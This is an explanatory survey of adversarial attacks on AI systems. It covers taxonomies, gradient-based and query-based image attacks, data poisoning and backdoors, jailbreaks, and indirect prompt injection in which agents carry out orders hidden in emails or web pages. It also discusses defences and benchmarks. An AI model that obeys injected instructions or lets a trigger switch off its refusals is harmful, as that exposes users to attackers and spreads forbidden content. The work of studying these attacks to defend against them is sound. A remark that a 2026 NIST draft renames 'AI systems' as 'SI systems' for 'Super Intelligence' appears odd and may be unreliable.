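# Adversarial attacks that make AI systems spread harmful content or act unsafely

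## What an adversarial attack is and how Lin et al. classify them

An adversarial attack is a deliberate manipulation of an AI system's inputs or training data that makes the system fail in a way the attacker wants. An attacker might make an image recogniser misidentify an object by changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. Attackers also slip false examples into training sets, coax chatbots into writing what their developers trained them to refuse, and hide instructions on web pages that an AI assistant will later read. Adversarial machine learning is the field that studies these attacks and the defences against them. It excludes accidental failures and conventional hacking, such as breaking into the server that runs a model.

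*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the earliest attacks on training data to 2006, against software that generates detection signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues carried out the first targeted attack on deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most current AI. They altered images so that a network assigned them to a wrong class the researchers had chosen. Many other methods followed, and *ML Attack Models* (Lin, Dang and colleagues, 2021) sorted them into categories. These categories still work well for image classifiers, but they fall short for chatbots and agents because those systems work differently.

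### Classifiers, loss functions and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For example, a toy classifier could label four-pixel images as "stop sign" or "other", where each pixel has a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It multiplies the four brightness values by the weights 3, −2, 4 and −1 and adds the results to get a sum s. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts s into a probability p that the image shows a stop sign, and the classifier returns "stop sign" whenever p is above one half. For a stop-sign image with pixels (0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.7), the sum is 1.5 − 1.2 + 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.8, so p ≈ 0.69 and the classifier correctly returns "stop sign".

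A loss function measures how wrong an answer is. For an image of a stop sign, a common choice is L = −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the right label. The loss is zero when p is 1 and rises as p falls. In the example, L ≈ 0.37. Developers train the classifier by adjusting its weights over many labelled examples until the loss is small. To know which way to adjust them, they compute the gradient, a list of slopes that shows how fast the loss changes as each weight increases slightly.

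A developer trains the classifier by changing its weights to lower the loss on fixed images, but an attacker can leave the weights alone and change the image to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the four pixels is (−0.93, 0.62, −1.24, 0.31), so darkening the first and third pixels and brightening the other two raises the loss. Shifting each pixel by 0.1 in these directions changes the image to (0.4, 0.7, 0.2, 0.8). The sum then falls to −0.2 and p to 0.45, the loss rises to 0.80, and the classifier labels the image "other".

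The altered image is an adversarial example, an input changed, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. The 0.1 is the perturbation budget (ε), the largest change the attacker may make. Real image classifiers have many layers of weights and far larger inputs (a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels holds 268,203 numbers), but standard software routinely computes the gradient for them too. Lin and colleagues give the example of a cat photograph that a well-known classifier labelled a bookcase, with 99.83 per cent confidence, after a change of at most 3 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

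### Language models and agents

A language model also turns numbers into probabilities, but its possible answers are the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns each token a probability of coming next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A chatbot generates its reply this way, by continuing a document that usually starts with the developer's instructions (the system prompt), followed by the user's message and any files or web pages the application has fetched.

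Developers first train a language model to predict the next token on huge amounts of text, much of it scraped from the internet. This gives the model many abilities, some of them unwanted. Developers then train it further on example answers written by people and on human judgements of which of two answers is better, partly to make it refuse harmful requests. The harmful abilities can remain after this second stage, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that attackers can try to recover them.

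The other weak point is that language models receive data and instructions in a single stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the models' security problems to this lack of separate channels. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database executes commands that a visitor has typed into a form field.

An agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop and connects it to tools such as a browser, an email account or a code interpreter. In each round, the model outputs the name of a tool and the inputs for it, and the program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input for the next round. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. The text of each message becomes part of the model's input, so if one message contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model may treat it as an order from the user and carry it out with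 its next tool call. This failure can do damage directly, for example by sending a message or deleting a file, whereas a classifier's wrong label does damage only if something acts on it.

### Threat models

A system may withstand one attacker and be defenceless against another, so calling it "robust" means little without a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

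Vassilev and colleagues start their classification of attackers' goals from the three standard concerns of computer security. An attack on availability stops other people from using the system. An attack on integrity makes the system perform its task wrongly, in the way the attacker wants. An attack on privacy extracts information that the system should not reveal. The stop-sign example is an attack on integrity, as are most attacks involving harmful content and unsafe behaviour.

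Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only its outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its weights. The attacker's knowledge of the defences matters just as much. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, and it may succeed even if that defence stops every attack on a fixed list of old ones. Vassilev and colleagues observe that new defences often look very powerful but soon fail against attacks their inventors had not foreseen. They want people who propose a defence to try to break it themselves.

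Attackers differ in capability. Some can alter the training data, its labels, the model's weights, the source code of the learning algorithm or the inputs to the finished model, while others can only send queries and read the answers. Knowing a model does not imply being able to change it. Anyone who downloads an openly released model knows everything about it, yet cannot change the copy that a company runs on its own servers. They can still use that knowledge to work out an attack on the downloaded copy, then send it to the company's copy as an ordinary query.

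In a complete threat model for a car's camera, the attacker might want the camera to misclassify a stop sign as another sign, know nothing about the car's software, and be able to put stickers on the sign but not touch the car. Changing any of these conditions changes the experiment needed to test the car.

### The categories of the 2021 chapter

Lin and colleagues wrote their chapter for a CRC Press volume on the security of machine learning. It catalogues other researchers' attack methods and formally defines most of them. Its stated purpose is to raise awareness among people who will build future systems. Most of the chapter concerns image classifiers, because most adversarial examples published at the time did. The introduction also mentions audio, text and network traffic, but the chapter does not discuss chatbots or harmful content. It covers defences mainly when describing attacks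 that defeat them, and the conclusion refers readers to a list of other publications for the rest.

Its central definition starts with an input x that a classifier correctly labels y, and some other label t. An adversarial attack changes x into x′ so that the classifier labels it t, while keeping the distance between x and x′ small: ‖x′ − x‖ₚ < ε. The subscript p specifies the distance measure. The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed, which in the four-pixel example is 4. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, here 0.2. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, here 0.1. This defines a targeted attack, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label.

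The chapter divides attacks first by whether they target the finished model's inputs or its training, and then by what the attacker has available.

| Category | What the attacker has | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The full model, including its weights | Computes how to change the input, usually from gradients, until the label flips |
| Black-box, transfer | A substitute model, often trained on the target's own answers | Builds an adversarial example on the substitute and submits it to the target |
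| Black-box, score-based | The target's confidence scores | Tries small changes and keeps those that lower confidence in the right label |
| Black-box, decision-based | The target's final label only | Searches by trial and error, for example by moving an input that already gets the wrong label closer to the original |
| Poisoning, label flipping | Power over some training labels | Relabels training examples, at random or by calculation |
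| Poisoning, clean-label | Power to add training examples, but not to label them | Adds innocent-looking, correctly labelled examples that the model will confuse with a chosen target |
| Poisoning, backdoor | Power over training data or the training process | Trains in an error that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal |

In a score-based attack on the toy classifier, an attacker who cannot see the weights raises the first pixel by 0.01, submits the image, and finds that the stop-sign probability rises from 0.690 to 0.696. Brightening that pixel makes the correct label more likely, so the attacker darkens it. Repeating this for each pixel recovers the directions of the gradient. This takes many queries on a real image, but it means that a defence that only hides the gradient offers little protection.

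Transfer attacks depend on transferability, the tendency of an attack built on one model to work on another. Two classifiers with different architectures or training data often make the same mistake on the same altered image. Lin and colleagues consider black-box attacks more practical than white-box ones because companies keep the details of their models confidential. Researchers had nonetheless published more white-box attacks. White-box experiments are still useful as a worst case.

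Data poisoning means corrupting training data to change what a model learns. In one of the chapter's mundane examples, a developer pays strangers to label images, and any of them can mislabel some on purpose. A clean-label attacker doesn't need to mislabel anything. They can post a doctored picture online and wait for a data-collecting program to pick it up, and the picture corrupts the model even though an honest annotator labels it correctly. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears in the input. It can arrive through a contractor who trains the model for a client, through a ready-made model that someone downloads and adapts, or through one dishonest participant in federated learning, where many parties train a shared model without showing each other their data. In each case, the model still performs well on the victim's usual check,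 which measures accuracy on clean test examples.

### Why the definition does not fit prompts

The definition requires x′ to be close to x so that the true label stays the same. A changed answer counts as an error only under that condition. If an attacker swapped a photograph of a stop sign for one of a speed-limit sign, the classifier's answer would change, but the new answer would be right.

Someone attacking a chatbot doesn't have to preserve an original input, because the output alone shows whether the attack worked. If the model writes out instructions for making a weapon, it has failed, whatever the prompt looked like. The attacker may wrap the request in a role-play, translate it into a less common language, or spread it over a conversation in which each message seems harmless. Vassilev and colleagues list all of these as known techniques, and none of them relies on making a small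 change to an existing input.

One could try to keep the definition by letting x be the blunt request, which the model refuses, treating refusal as the correct label, and counting any reworded x′ that gets an answer as an attack. This works quite well for some methods. Optimisation-based attacks often leave the request unchanged and search for a string of characters to put before or after it, sometimes using gradients, much as in the four-pixel example. But this version of the definition no longer includes ε. The added string can be long and unlike anything a person would write, and only the purpose of the request has to stay the same.

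Lin and colleagues also describe a looser notion, the semantic attack, which comes closer to covering jailbreaks. The attacker rotates an image slightly or shifts its colours, which may change the pixel values a great deal, but a person still recognises the same object. Their condition is β(x) = β(x′), where β stands for the human visual system. This requires the two images to have the same meaning rather than similar pixel values, but it still compares the attack with an original, and a jailbreaker can write a prompt from scratch.

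The fit is worse for instructions hidden in an email or a web page. The user's request is legitimate, and the page may be accurate apart from the passage the attacker added. The model fails by carrying out a different task from the one it should have, and there is no correct label for it to miss.

Attacks that use prompts have no ε, which makes their results harder to compare. Two teams that attack image classifiers can both report how often they succeed with changes of at most 0.1. For prompts, the nearest equivalents are the number of attempts, the length of the conversation and the attacker's access to the model, which experimenters choose as they please. A person or a second model also has to judge which answers are harmful. The usual measure, the attack success rate, can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of targets on which an attack works. Suppose a tester tries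 100 forbidden requests ten times each and gets 100 harmful answers. The rate by attempts is 10 per cent. The rate by targets is 100 per cent if every request worked once, but 10 per cent if ten requests worked every time.

### Later taxonomies

Vassilev and colleagues deal with the mismatch by splitting the field in two. For predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers to inputs, they keep categories similar to those in the 2021 chapter: evasion (altering inputs), poisoning and attacks on privacy. For generative AI, which produces text, images or other media, they add a fourth goal, misuse enablement, to the original three. An attacker with this goal wants to get around the owner's restrictions on a system's outputs, which does not involve an original input or a distance from it.

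The NIST report adds a capability called resource control, which is the power to change documents or web pages that a model will take in while it runs. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input to override those of its developer or user, and it is indirect when the attacker hides them in a page, email or file. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, but is often the victim of an indirect injection, which a third party carries out. A company can therefore ban a customer who keeps trying to jailbreak its chatbot, but banning customers won't stop a stranger who has planted text on a website. The terms overlap somewhat, since the NIST report also describes jailbreak techniques used inside indirect injections.

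Poisoning attacks also have competing classifications. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of attacks on training data, divides them into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks. Indiscriminate attacks aim to raise the model's error rate on clean inputs generally. The 2021 chapter classifies label flipping and clean-label attacks by what the attacker does to the data, while the survey classifies attacks mainly by what the attacker wants, so the same attack can belong to a category in each. A clean-label attack, for example, is usually also a targeted one. Lin and colleagues call an attack "targeted" when the attacker chooses which wrong label the model produces, whereas Vassilev and colleagues, when writing about poisoning, use the term for attacks meant to cause errors on a few chosen inputs.

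The NIST authors set countermeasures beside each class of attack, which the 2021 chapter does not. Several terms come up again and again:

- Adversarial training is training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them.
- A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget changes the output. For images the budget is typically an ε, and for prompts it is much less obvious what to put in its place.
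- A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens a chatbot's inputs or outputs for harmful content. Being a classifier, it is itself open to attack.
- Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent in order to find its weaknesses.

According to Vassilev and colleagues, most countermeasures are backed by experience suggesting that they work, but lack the kind of proof that modern cryptography often relies on.

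NIST has since turned to agents. On 9 November 2026 it released a draft successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), by Vassilev, Hamin and colleagues, and invited comments until 18 December. The draft keeps the ordering by type of system, stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In its announcement, NIST (2026) describes the new edition as focused on attacks on agentic systems, with a separate index for them. In the 2025 edition agents had taken up about half a page of their own, where the authors called security research on them early-stage. (The draft speaks of "SI systems", short for Super Intelligence, where earlier editions had "AI systems".)

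### Where harmful content and unsafe behaviour fall

Neither taxonomy has a heading for "harmful content" or "unsafe behaviour". The same kind of attack can lead to either harm, depending on what the system is for.

| Route of attack | Harmful content | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Altered input to a classifier | A banned image gets past a content filter | A vehicle takes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign |
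| Corrupted training data | A trigger phrase switches off a chatbot's refusals | A coding assistant suggests insecure code |
| Jailbreak or other prompt by the user | A chatbot writes material that its training taught it to refuse | An agent runs the user's own commands on a company's database |
| Indirect prompt injection | A summary passes false claims on to the reader | An agent carries out an attacker's task in place of the user's |

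The 2021 chapter covers the first two routes for classifiers, so it leaves out most of the harmful-content column. In NIST's terms, a jailbreak that produces forbidden text is misuse enablement, whereas a summary full of planted falsehoods is an integrity violation. The jailbreaker gets the text they asked for, which may harm others, while the false summary deceives its reader.

Poisoning can spread harmful content without any chatbot. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* describes how a group of extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels, labeled "Jewish baby strollers", to poison Google's image search. The attack was technically crude, close to plain label flipping, but it was harmful because people who searched for the phrase would find those pictures.

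Attacks on availability and privacy are less relevant to harmful content and unsafe actions, though the categories can overlap. For example, an agent that forwards private email to a stranger both leaks information and acts unsafely.

### What a literature survey can show

All of these works are surveys of published research, which limits what they can support. They are good evidence of the range of ways AI systems can fail. One careful experiment that makes a classifier mistake a cat for a bookcase shows that classifiers can fail in that way. A survey that gathers many such experiments, with the attacker's knowledge and powers specified for each, gives a designer a list of things to worry about.

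The number of published methods doesn't show how common the attacks are, because researchers publish attacks that are new and that work, whether or not anyone has used them outside the laboratory. The 2021 chapter covers eight white-box methods and six black-box ones, but it describes the black-box kind as more practical. Counting methods would therefore wrongly suggest that real attackers favor white-box attacks.

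Success rates do not carry over from one paper to another either. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results in the field are routinely incomparable because papers use different assumptions and methods, so an average across them would mean very little. The surveys are also incomplete. Lin and colleagues say they lacked the space for every method, and the NIST report does not attempt to cover the whole literature, which it puts at more than 11,354 papers on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Surveys also go out of date. For example, prompt injection takes up a large part of the 2025 taxonomy but is absent from the 2021 chapter.

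Concern about an attack is also a poor measure of how often it happens. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* cites a finding that poisoning is the largest worry for companies that deploy machine learning, but this doesn't show how often anyone poisons their data. The image-search episode did happen, but one case isn't enough to calculate a rate. That would require counting the attempts on a known set of systems over a known period, including failed and unreported ones.

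## Experiments with altered inputs to classifiers

Most experiments with altered inputs use a few standard collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats and trucks, at only 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 numbers per image), and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The experimenter takes a trained classifier and alters each test image within a set limit, ε. The share of altered images that the classifier still labels correctly is its robust accuracy, and the share of unaltered images it labels correctly is its clean accuracy. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that had a clean accuracy of 94.78 per cent but a robust accuracy of zero, even though the attacker could change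 each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

### The fast gradient sign method

The attack on the four-pixel stop-sign classifier was an example of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It starts from a standard approximation. If an attacker changes an image x by a small amount δ, the loss for the right label y is roughly

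L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ∇L · δ

Here ∇L is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and the dot means multiplying each pixel's slope by the change in that pixel and adding up the results. The attacker can't alter the first term, so they make the second as large as possible. Under an L∞ budget each pixel may move by up to ε in either direction, whatever the other pixels do. A pixel with slope g therefore adds at most ε|g| to the loss, and it does so when it moves the full distance in the direction of its slope. Doing this for every pixel gives

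δ = ε · sign(∇L)

In the four-pixel example, the absolute values of the slopes sum to 3.10, so with ε = 0.1 the formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.31, from 0.37 to 0.68. The loss rose to 0.80 because it curves upwards, which the approximation ignores. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t computes the gradient of the loss for t and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

If the budget limits the straight-line (L2) distance instead, the best direction is the gradient itself, scaled to length ε:

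δ = ε · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂

Lin and colleagues leave out the factor ε here, which would give every perturbation a length of 1 regardless of the budget. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this variant as "Fast Gradient L2". On the four-pixel image, an L2 step of length 0.2 lowers the score by about 1.10, compared with 1.0 for the sign step, which has the same length.

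An example with four pixels understates the attack's strength. Take a classifier that multiplies 1,000 inputs by weights of +0.05 or −0.05 and adds up the results. If the attacker can change each input by at most ε = 0.02, each change can shift the score by 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The attacker chooses every change to lower the score, so it falls by 1.0. A score of 0.5 becomes −0.5, and the probability of the right label drops from 0.62 to 0.38. If each input instead moves up or down by 0.02 at random, most of the shifts cancel. The score then typically changes by about 0.001 × √1,000 ≈ 0.03, which changes the probability by less than one percentage point.

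In general, a deliberately chosen change shifts the score by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. Its effect relative to random noise grows roughly as √n, so it is about 32 times as large here and more than 500 times as large for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels. A classifier can therefore handle a grainy photograph well yet fail when someone adds a much fainter pattern computed to mislead it. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers, but this is one of several competing explanations.

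In the team's experiments, FGSM caused high error rates with little computation. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, one network mislabelled 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. Changes of this size are visible, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, the error rate was 87.15 per cent. The team also tested whether training on randomly noisy digits would help. A network trained with noise of ±ε on every pixel still mislabelled 86.2 per cent of the FGSM images.

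### Iterated attacks and minimal changes

FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image, which becomes a poor guide to the classifier's behaviour further from that image. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reports FGSM error rates of around 63 to 69 per cent on ImageNet for perturbation limits from 2 to 32, so raising the limit sixteenfold made the attack little more effective.

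The basic iterative method (BIM), by Alexey Kurakin and colleagues, takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Clip(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)))

The Clip operation moves a pixel back if it is more than ε from its original value or outside the permitted brightness range. Extra steps don't improve the attack on a linear classifier like the four-pixel one, because the signs of its gradient never change. They can help against a deep network, because the attack can adjust as the signs change.

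Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure, but it starts from a random point within the budget. The attacker can run it from many starting points and keep the most damaging result. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the final losses for any one original image were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture was reasonable, although Auto-PGD, a later refinement that adjusts its own step size, has proved somewhat stronger.

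DeepFool looks for the smallest change that flips the label, rather than keeping the change within a fixed limit. It treats the boundary between two labels as if it were flat, moves the image straight towards it, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. The four-pixel classifier's boundary, where the score is zero, really is flat. From a score of 0.8, the smallest change that reaches it is (−0.080, 0.053, −0.107, 0.027), a distance of 0.146, compared with 0.2 for the FGSM step. With more than two labels, DeepFool moves towards the nearest boundary at each step. It doesn't guarantee the smallest possible change, because the boundary that is nearest under the flat approximation may not be the nearest in the real network.

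Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, pointed out that FGSM's design favours speed over small changes. Their own attack is slower and more thorough. In its L2 version, it minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · g(x′), where g(x′) = max(Z_other − Z_t, −κ)

Z_t is the network's raw score for the target label, before conversion to a probability, and Z_other is the highest raw score among the other labels. The first term keeps the change small, while the second raises the target label's score above all others. With κ = 0, the second term has no further effect once the target label leads, and the optimisation then only shrinks the change. A larger κ requires a wider lead, which makes the altered image more likely to fool other models too. The attacker searches for the smallest c that still produces the wrong label. A change of variables, x′ = ½(tanh w + 1),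 keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, so the attacker can use ordinary optimisation software.

Lin and colleagues describe three further white-box attacks. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) extends DeepFool by repeatedly pulling the altered image back towards the original. The Shadow attack allows larger changes but penalises ones that look unnatural, such as uneven colour shifts. It can defeat some certified defences. The Wasserstein attack measures a change by how far it moves brightness across the image, so shifting an object slightly counts as a small change.

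### Attacks that only see the model's answers

In a transfer attack, the attacker needs labelled images to train the substitute model. They can get the labels by querying the target model. If the target accepts few queries, they can label the images by hand or use an existing labelled dataset. The perturbation usually has to be somewhat larger than in a direct attack because the two models' decision boundaries differ slightly.

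Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), by Chen and colleagues, needs no substitute. It estimates the gradient from confidence scores, as in the earlier score-based attack on the four-pixel classifier, but moves each pixel value both up and down by a small amount h:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ means "change only the i-th number". Each slope takes two queries, so a full gradient takes 8 for the four-pixel classifier and 536,406 for a 299-by-299 colour image. The attack also needs many steps. Chen and colleagues reduced the number of queries by updating a few pixels at a time, searching over a smaller image and then enlarging it, and starting with the pixels near the main object. According to Lin and colleagues, ZOO matches the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack but requires thousands of queries.

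The Square attack doesn't use gradients. It picks a random square in the image, shifts every pixel inside it up or down by the maximum allowed amount, and keeps the change if the target's confidence in the correct label falls relative to the other labels. The squares shrink as the search continues. The attack uses the maximum shift because other researchers had found with PGD that successful perturbations are mostly at the limit. It is sometimes competitive with white-box attacks.

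Some systems return only a label. The Boundary attack starts from an image that already gets a wrong label and takes small random steps towards the original, rejecting any step that restores the right label. Most of its queries go to rejected steps. HopSkipJump uses queries more efficiently. It finds the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between the wrongly labelled image and the original, then queries a batch of random points nearby. It averages the directions of the points that get the wrong label to estimate which direction leads away from the right label, takes a step that way, and repeats. The batch size starts at 100 and grows as the square root of the round number, so ten rounds take about 2,250 queries on top of those used to find the boundary.

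Rotating images takes even less effort. Engstrom and colleagues made ten versions of each image, each slightly rotated and shifted at random, and kept the one on which the classifier did worst. Those ten queries reduced accuracy significantly. Choosing the rotation with gradients worked less well than trying many angles, because the loss rises and falls irregularly as an image turns.

### Adversarial training

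Mądry and colleagues expressed attack and defence as a single problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker's task, the inner maximum, is to find the worst change to an image within the budget. The developer's task, the outer minimum, is to choose weights θ that keep the average loss low on the images changed this way. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each batch of training images and updates the weights using the altered images and their original labels. As the weights change, PGD finds new weaknesses and further training corrects them.

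In a linear classifier, the worst attack lowers the right label's score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 for the four-pixel classifier. Training against this attack shrinks weights unless they help enough on clean images to offset that loss. The classifier therefore loses some weak clues that would have helped it when there was no attack.

The effectiveness of adversarial training depends heavily on the strength of the attack in the inner loop. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained their MNIST network on FGSM images and cut its error rate on such images from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. But when Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large budgets, the networks learned the peculiarities of that attack and had no resistance to PGD. Training with PGD worked only in large networks, while small ones gave every image the same label.

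The table shows how their larger CIFAR-10 network performed after PGD training with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.3% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD with 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD with 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| PGD with 7 steps, transferred from a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD with 7 steps, transferred from a copy without adversarial training | 86.0% |

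A tester who had tried only the weakest transfer attack would have concluded that the network was almost invulnerable. The defence also reduced accuracy on unaltered images by about eight points, from the 95.2 per cent that the same architecture reached with ordinary training. It requires more computing power too. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation for a training step with the usual ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary step.

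The resistance also depends on the budget used in training. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network kept 89.3 per cent accuracy under their strongest attack at ε = 0.3, its training budget, but its accuracy dropped sharply at slightly larger budgets. Training against one kind of change may not help with another. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks on images overlaid with coloured geometric patterns. The networks learned to handle new patterns but not new colours.

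### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many other defences seemed to work because they made the gradient useless to an attacker, which researchers call gradient masking. Suppose the developer of the four-pixel classifier rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score. A tiny change to a pixel now usually makes no difference, so the slopes are zero and FGSM has no direction to follow. But rounding doesn't change the old adversarial example (0.4, 0.7, 0.2, 0.8), so the classifier still labels it "other". The attacker can still find it by computing the gradient as if the rounding weren't there.

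If a model resists white-box attacks better than black-box ones, that is a warning sign that its defence is flawed. Knowing more about a model should never make it harder to attack, since the attacker can always ignore the extra knowledge. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports this pattern in networks trained on FGSM images. The researchers who noticed it beat the defence by taking a small random step before computing the gradient.

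*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the team broke six of these completely and one partially. When computing the attacks, they replaced steps that had no usable gradient with smooth approximations, and averaged the gradient over many random draws if a defence added randomness. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking.

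All nine papers had reported tests against attacks, but the tests were inadequate because they mostly used standard methods. Athalye and his co-authors instead adapted their attacks to each defence. Carlini and Wagner had achieved similar success earlier against ten other defences by rewriting the function that their attack minimises to suit each one. Automated checks can now detect part of the problem. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a testing tool that flagged 11 of 12 set-ups known to mask gradients, although with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 64 per cent.

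### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adapting an attack to every new defence takes expert time, and two experts may not try equally hard. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein therefore assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of Auto-PGD that maximise different losses, and the others are FAB and Square. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Square helps guard against gradient masking because it never uses a gradient.

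RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank models on the same images with the same budgets. Its maintainers started it because more than 3,000 papers on robustness had left it unclear which methods worked. They restrict the kinds of model they accept, to keep out designs that merely make gradient-based attacks fail, and they invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack appears to have overestimated a model's robustness. A leaderboard score is still an upper limit because, as Salvatore and colleagues note, a stronger attack that nobody has found yet could only lower it.

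*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust models on the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The table gives the most robust model for three of the tests.

| Test | Budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.60% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

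Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from about 46 to 75 per cent since 2017, and the current figure comes from a harder test. All three leading models use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after adversarial training. The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, so either recent progress has been slow or newer models have not been submitted.

Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary one exaggerates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the ordinary one may have a better architecture. When Bunzel compared models of the same architecture on ImageNet, the robust ones were on average 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered inputs. The CIFAR figures are less reliable, since for many models Bunzel had to use a related architecture instead. The loss is still large enough to matter to a company whose classifier mostly handles unaltered inputs.

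Small changes in procedure can change these rankings. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out the FAB attack, which its authors judged too weak to matter, and tested on a quarter of the images. Its scores were about half a percentage point higher than the leaderboard's, enough to reorder models with similar scores.

### Larger models and more data

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether computing power alone could close the remaining gap on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the resulting losses to the formula

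L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, while E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. The team used the formula to divide their computing budget between model size and data, and trained a network that reached 74 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, three points above the previous record.

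The same formula predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90 per cent. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, nearly a billion times as many as their best network needed. Such a long extrapolation could easily be wrong, and it assumes that training methods stay the same. Still, it suggests that simply building a bigger version of the 2024 models is unlikely to solve the problem.

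People didn't reach 100 per cent either. Bartoldson and colleagues showed volunteers images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network, and estimated that about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels. To fool a robust network, an attack sometimes has to change a picture of a horse so much that it looks like something else. The study was small, but it suggests that the realistic ceiling for this test is about 90 per cent, which would still leave a gap of about 15 points between the best network and people. Salvatore and colleagues write that the changes that fool networks do not fool people, which seems right for ordinary networks, whose adversarial examples look unchanged, but less so for the most robust ones.

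Zimmerli and colleagues studied the effect of scale without setting a limit, ε, on the size of the changes to the images. They tested 36 image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, on pictures with noise, overlaid patterns, pasted objects, blur and changes of artistic style. They measured each model's attack success rate, the share of correctly labelled images that it got wrong after the change. Ten times as much training data was associated with a rate about 3 percentage points lower, and a model ten times as large with a rate about 13 points lower. These two effects are hard to separate because bigger models were usually also trained on more data. The best model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3 per cent and beat models trained on about 155 times as much data, so the choice of data and training method clearly mattered as well.

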